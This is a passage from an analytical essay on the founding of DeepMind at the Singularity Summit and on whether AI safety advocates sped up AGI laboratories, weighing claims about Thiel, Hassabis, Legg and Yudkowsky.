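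Gebru and Torres could reply that this is a disagreement within one movement. Thiel and Yudkowsky disagree sharply about whether to stop, but both think that superintelligent machines are possible and that humanity's future may depend on them, which Gebru and Torres dispute. This reply preserves the claim about ideas but makes it rather weak, since by 2026 a great many people with no link to the movement thought the same. The financial claim is easier to test. It holds for DeepMind's first round, when Founders Fund supplied most of the money, but not for the later history, when Horizons Ventures and then Google supplied much more.

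### Whether safety advocates sped up the laboratories

Some people who fear AGI argued on LessWrong in 2025 that their own side had made things worse. In their view, safety advocates sped up the development of the technology they were trying to make safe. They told clever and ambitious people that AGI was possible and would be the most important invention in history, introduced founders to investors, invested their own money, and went to work for the laboratories.

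DeepMind is the natural first example, but Tallinn did not invest until the second round, and Thiel was not a safety advocate. The charge about the first round therefore rests on Legg, a founder, and on Yudkowsky's part in the introduction.

How much an introduction like that could speed up AGI depends on how much of the field's progress came from DeepMind. If it got DeepMind started a year earlier, and DeepMind was responsible for a tenth of all progress towards AGI, the field would have moved forward by a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. This figure could be much too low because it leaves out rivalry. If Musk and Altman started OpenAI in response to DeepMind, the introduction also added a second laboratory to the race.

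The release of ChatGPT offers some support for the argument. According to the LessWrong *Book Review*, OpenAI hurried the release because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch a similar product. Both companies had founders who talked about the danger of AI. But two companies with no interest in safety could have raced in the same way, perhaps with less hesitation beforehand.

Defending the advocates requires showing that the laboratories would have grown as quickly without them. The work in Toronto and at Google is some evidence for this, because it attracted money and talent on its own. Their accusers can answer that academics and Google's engineers were mostly not trying to build AGI, and that the advocates helped turn a set of useful techniques into a race for it. Settling the question would require knowing why the first hundred or so employees of DeepMind and OpenAI joined,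 and what they would have done instead.

The people who ran the Summit did not see themselves as raising money for AGI companies. Vassar, the Institute's president in 2010, told Metz and Davis in October 2025 that everybody's goal had always been to get people to pay attention to some simple arguments and check them. Yudkowsky had by then co-written a book whose title says that if anyone builds superhuman AI, everyone will die. Good intentions don't answer this accusation, which is about effects, but they do make it unlikely that the Institute would knowingly have accepted faster AI development in exchange for influence.

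### The Summit as a convenient venue

On the most modest reading, Hassabis used the Summit because Thiel would be around, and he would have used any other event that offered the same chance. Hodson called the lecture "an alibi", and Hassabis's claim that he spent a year preparing supports this. According to tianpan.co, he read everything he could find about Thiel and learnt that Thiel had played chess as a junior. The Summit didn't give Hassabis his ambition or his plan, because he had wanted to build AI since his teens and already had a name and a logo for the company.

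This reading leaves out Legg, who had links with the Institute before he met Hassabis and lectured on a subject he had worked on for years, so the conference was hardly a pretext for him. The reading also treats venues as interchangeable, which they may not have been. Hassabis could have made the same remark about bishops and knights at a chess tournament, but nobody there could have told Thiel whether a plan to build AGI made sense.

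If Thiel said that he agreed to the second meeting because Yudkowsky or Legg had vouched for the founders, the Summit would seem to have done much more than give them access to an investor. Those who think access was all it provided would reply that Thiel invited Hassabis back after they talked about chess, and that Founders Fund backed Vicarious without any help from the Summit. Their case would be stronger if Hassabis had also tried to get into other events where Thiel was due to appear in 2009 and 2010. If the Summit was the only one he tried, he probably chose it for its audience as well as for Thiel.
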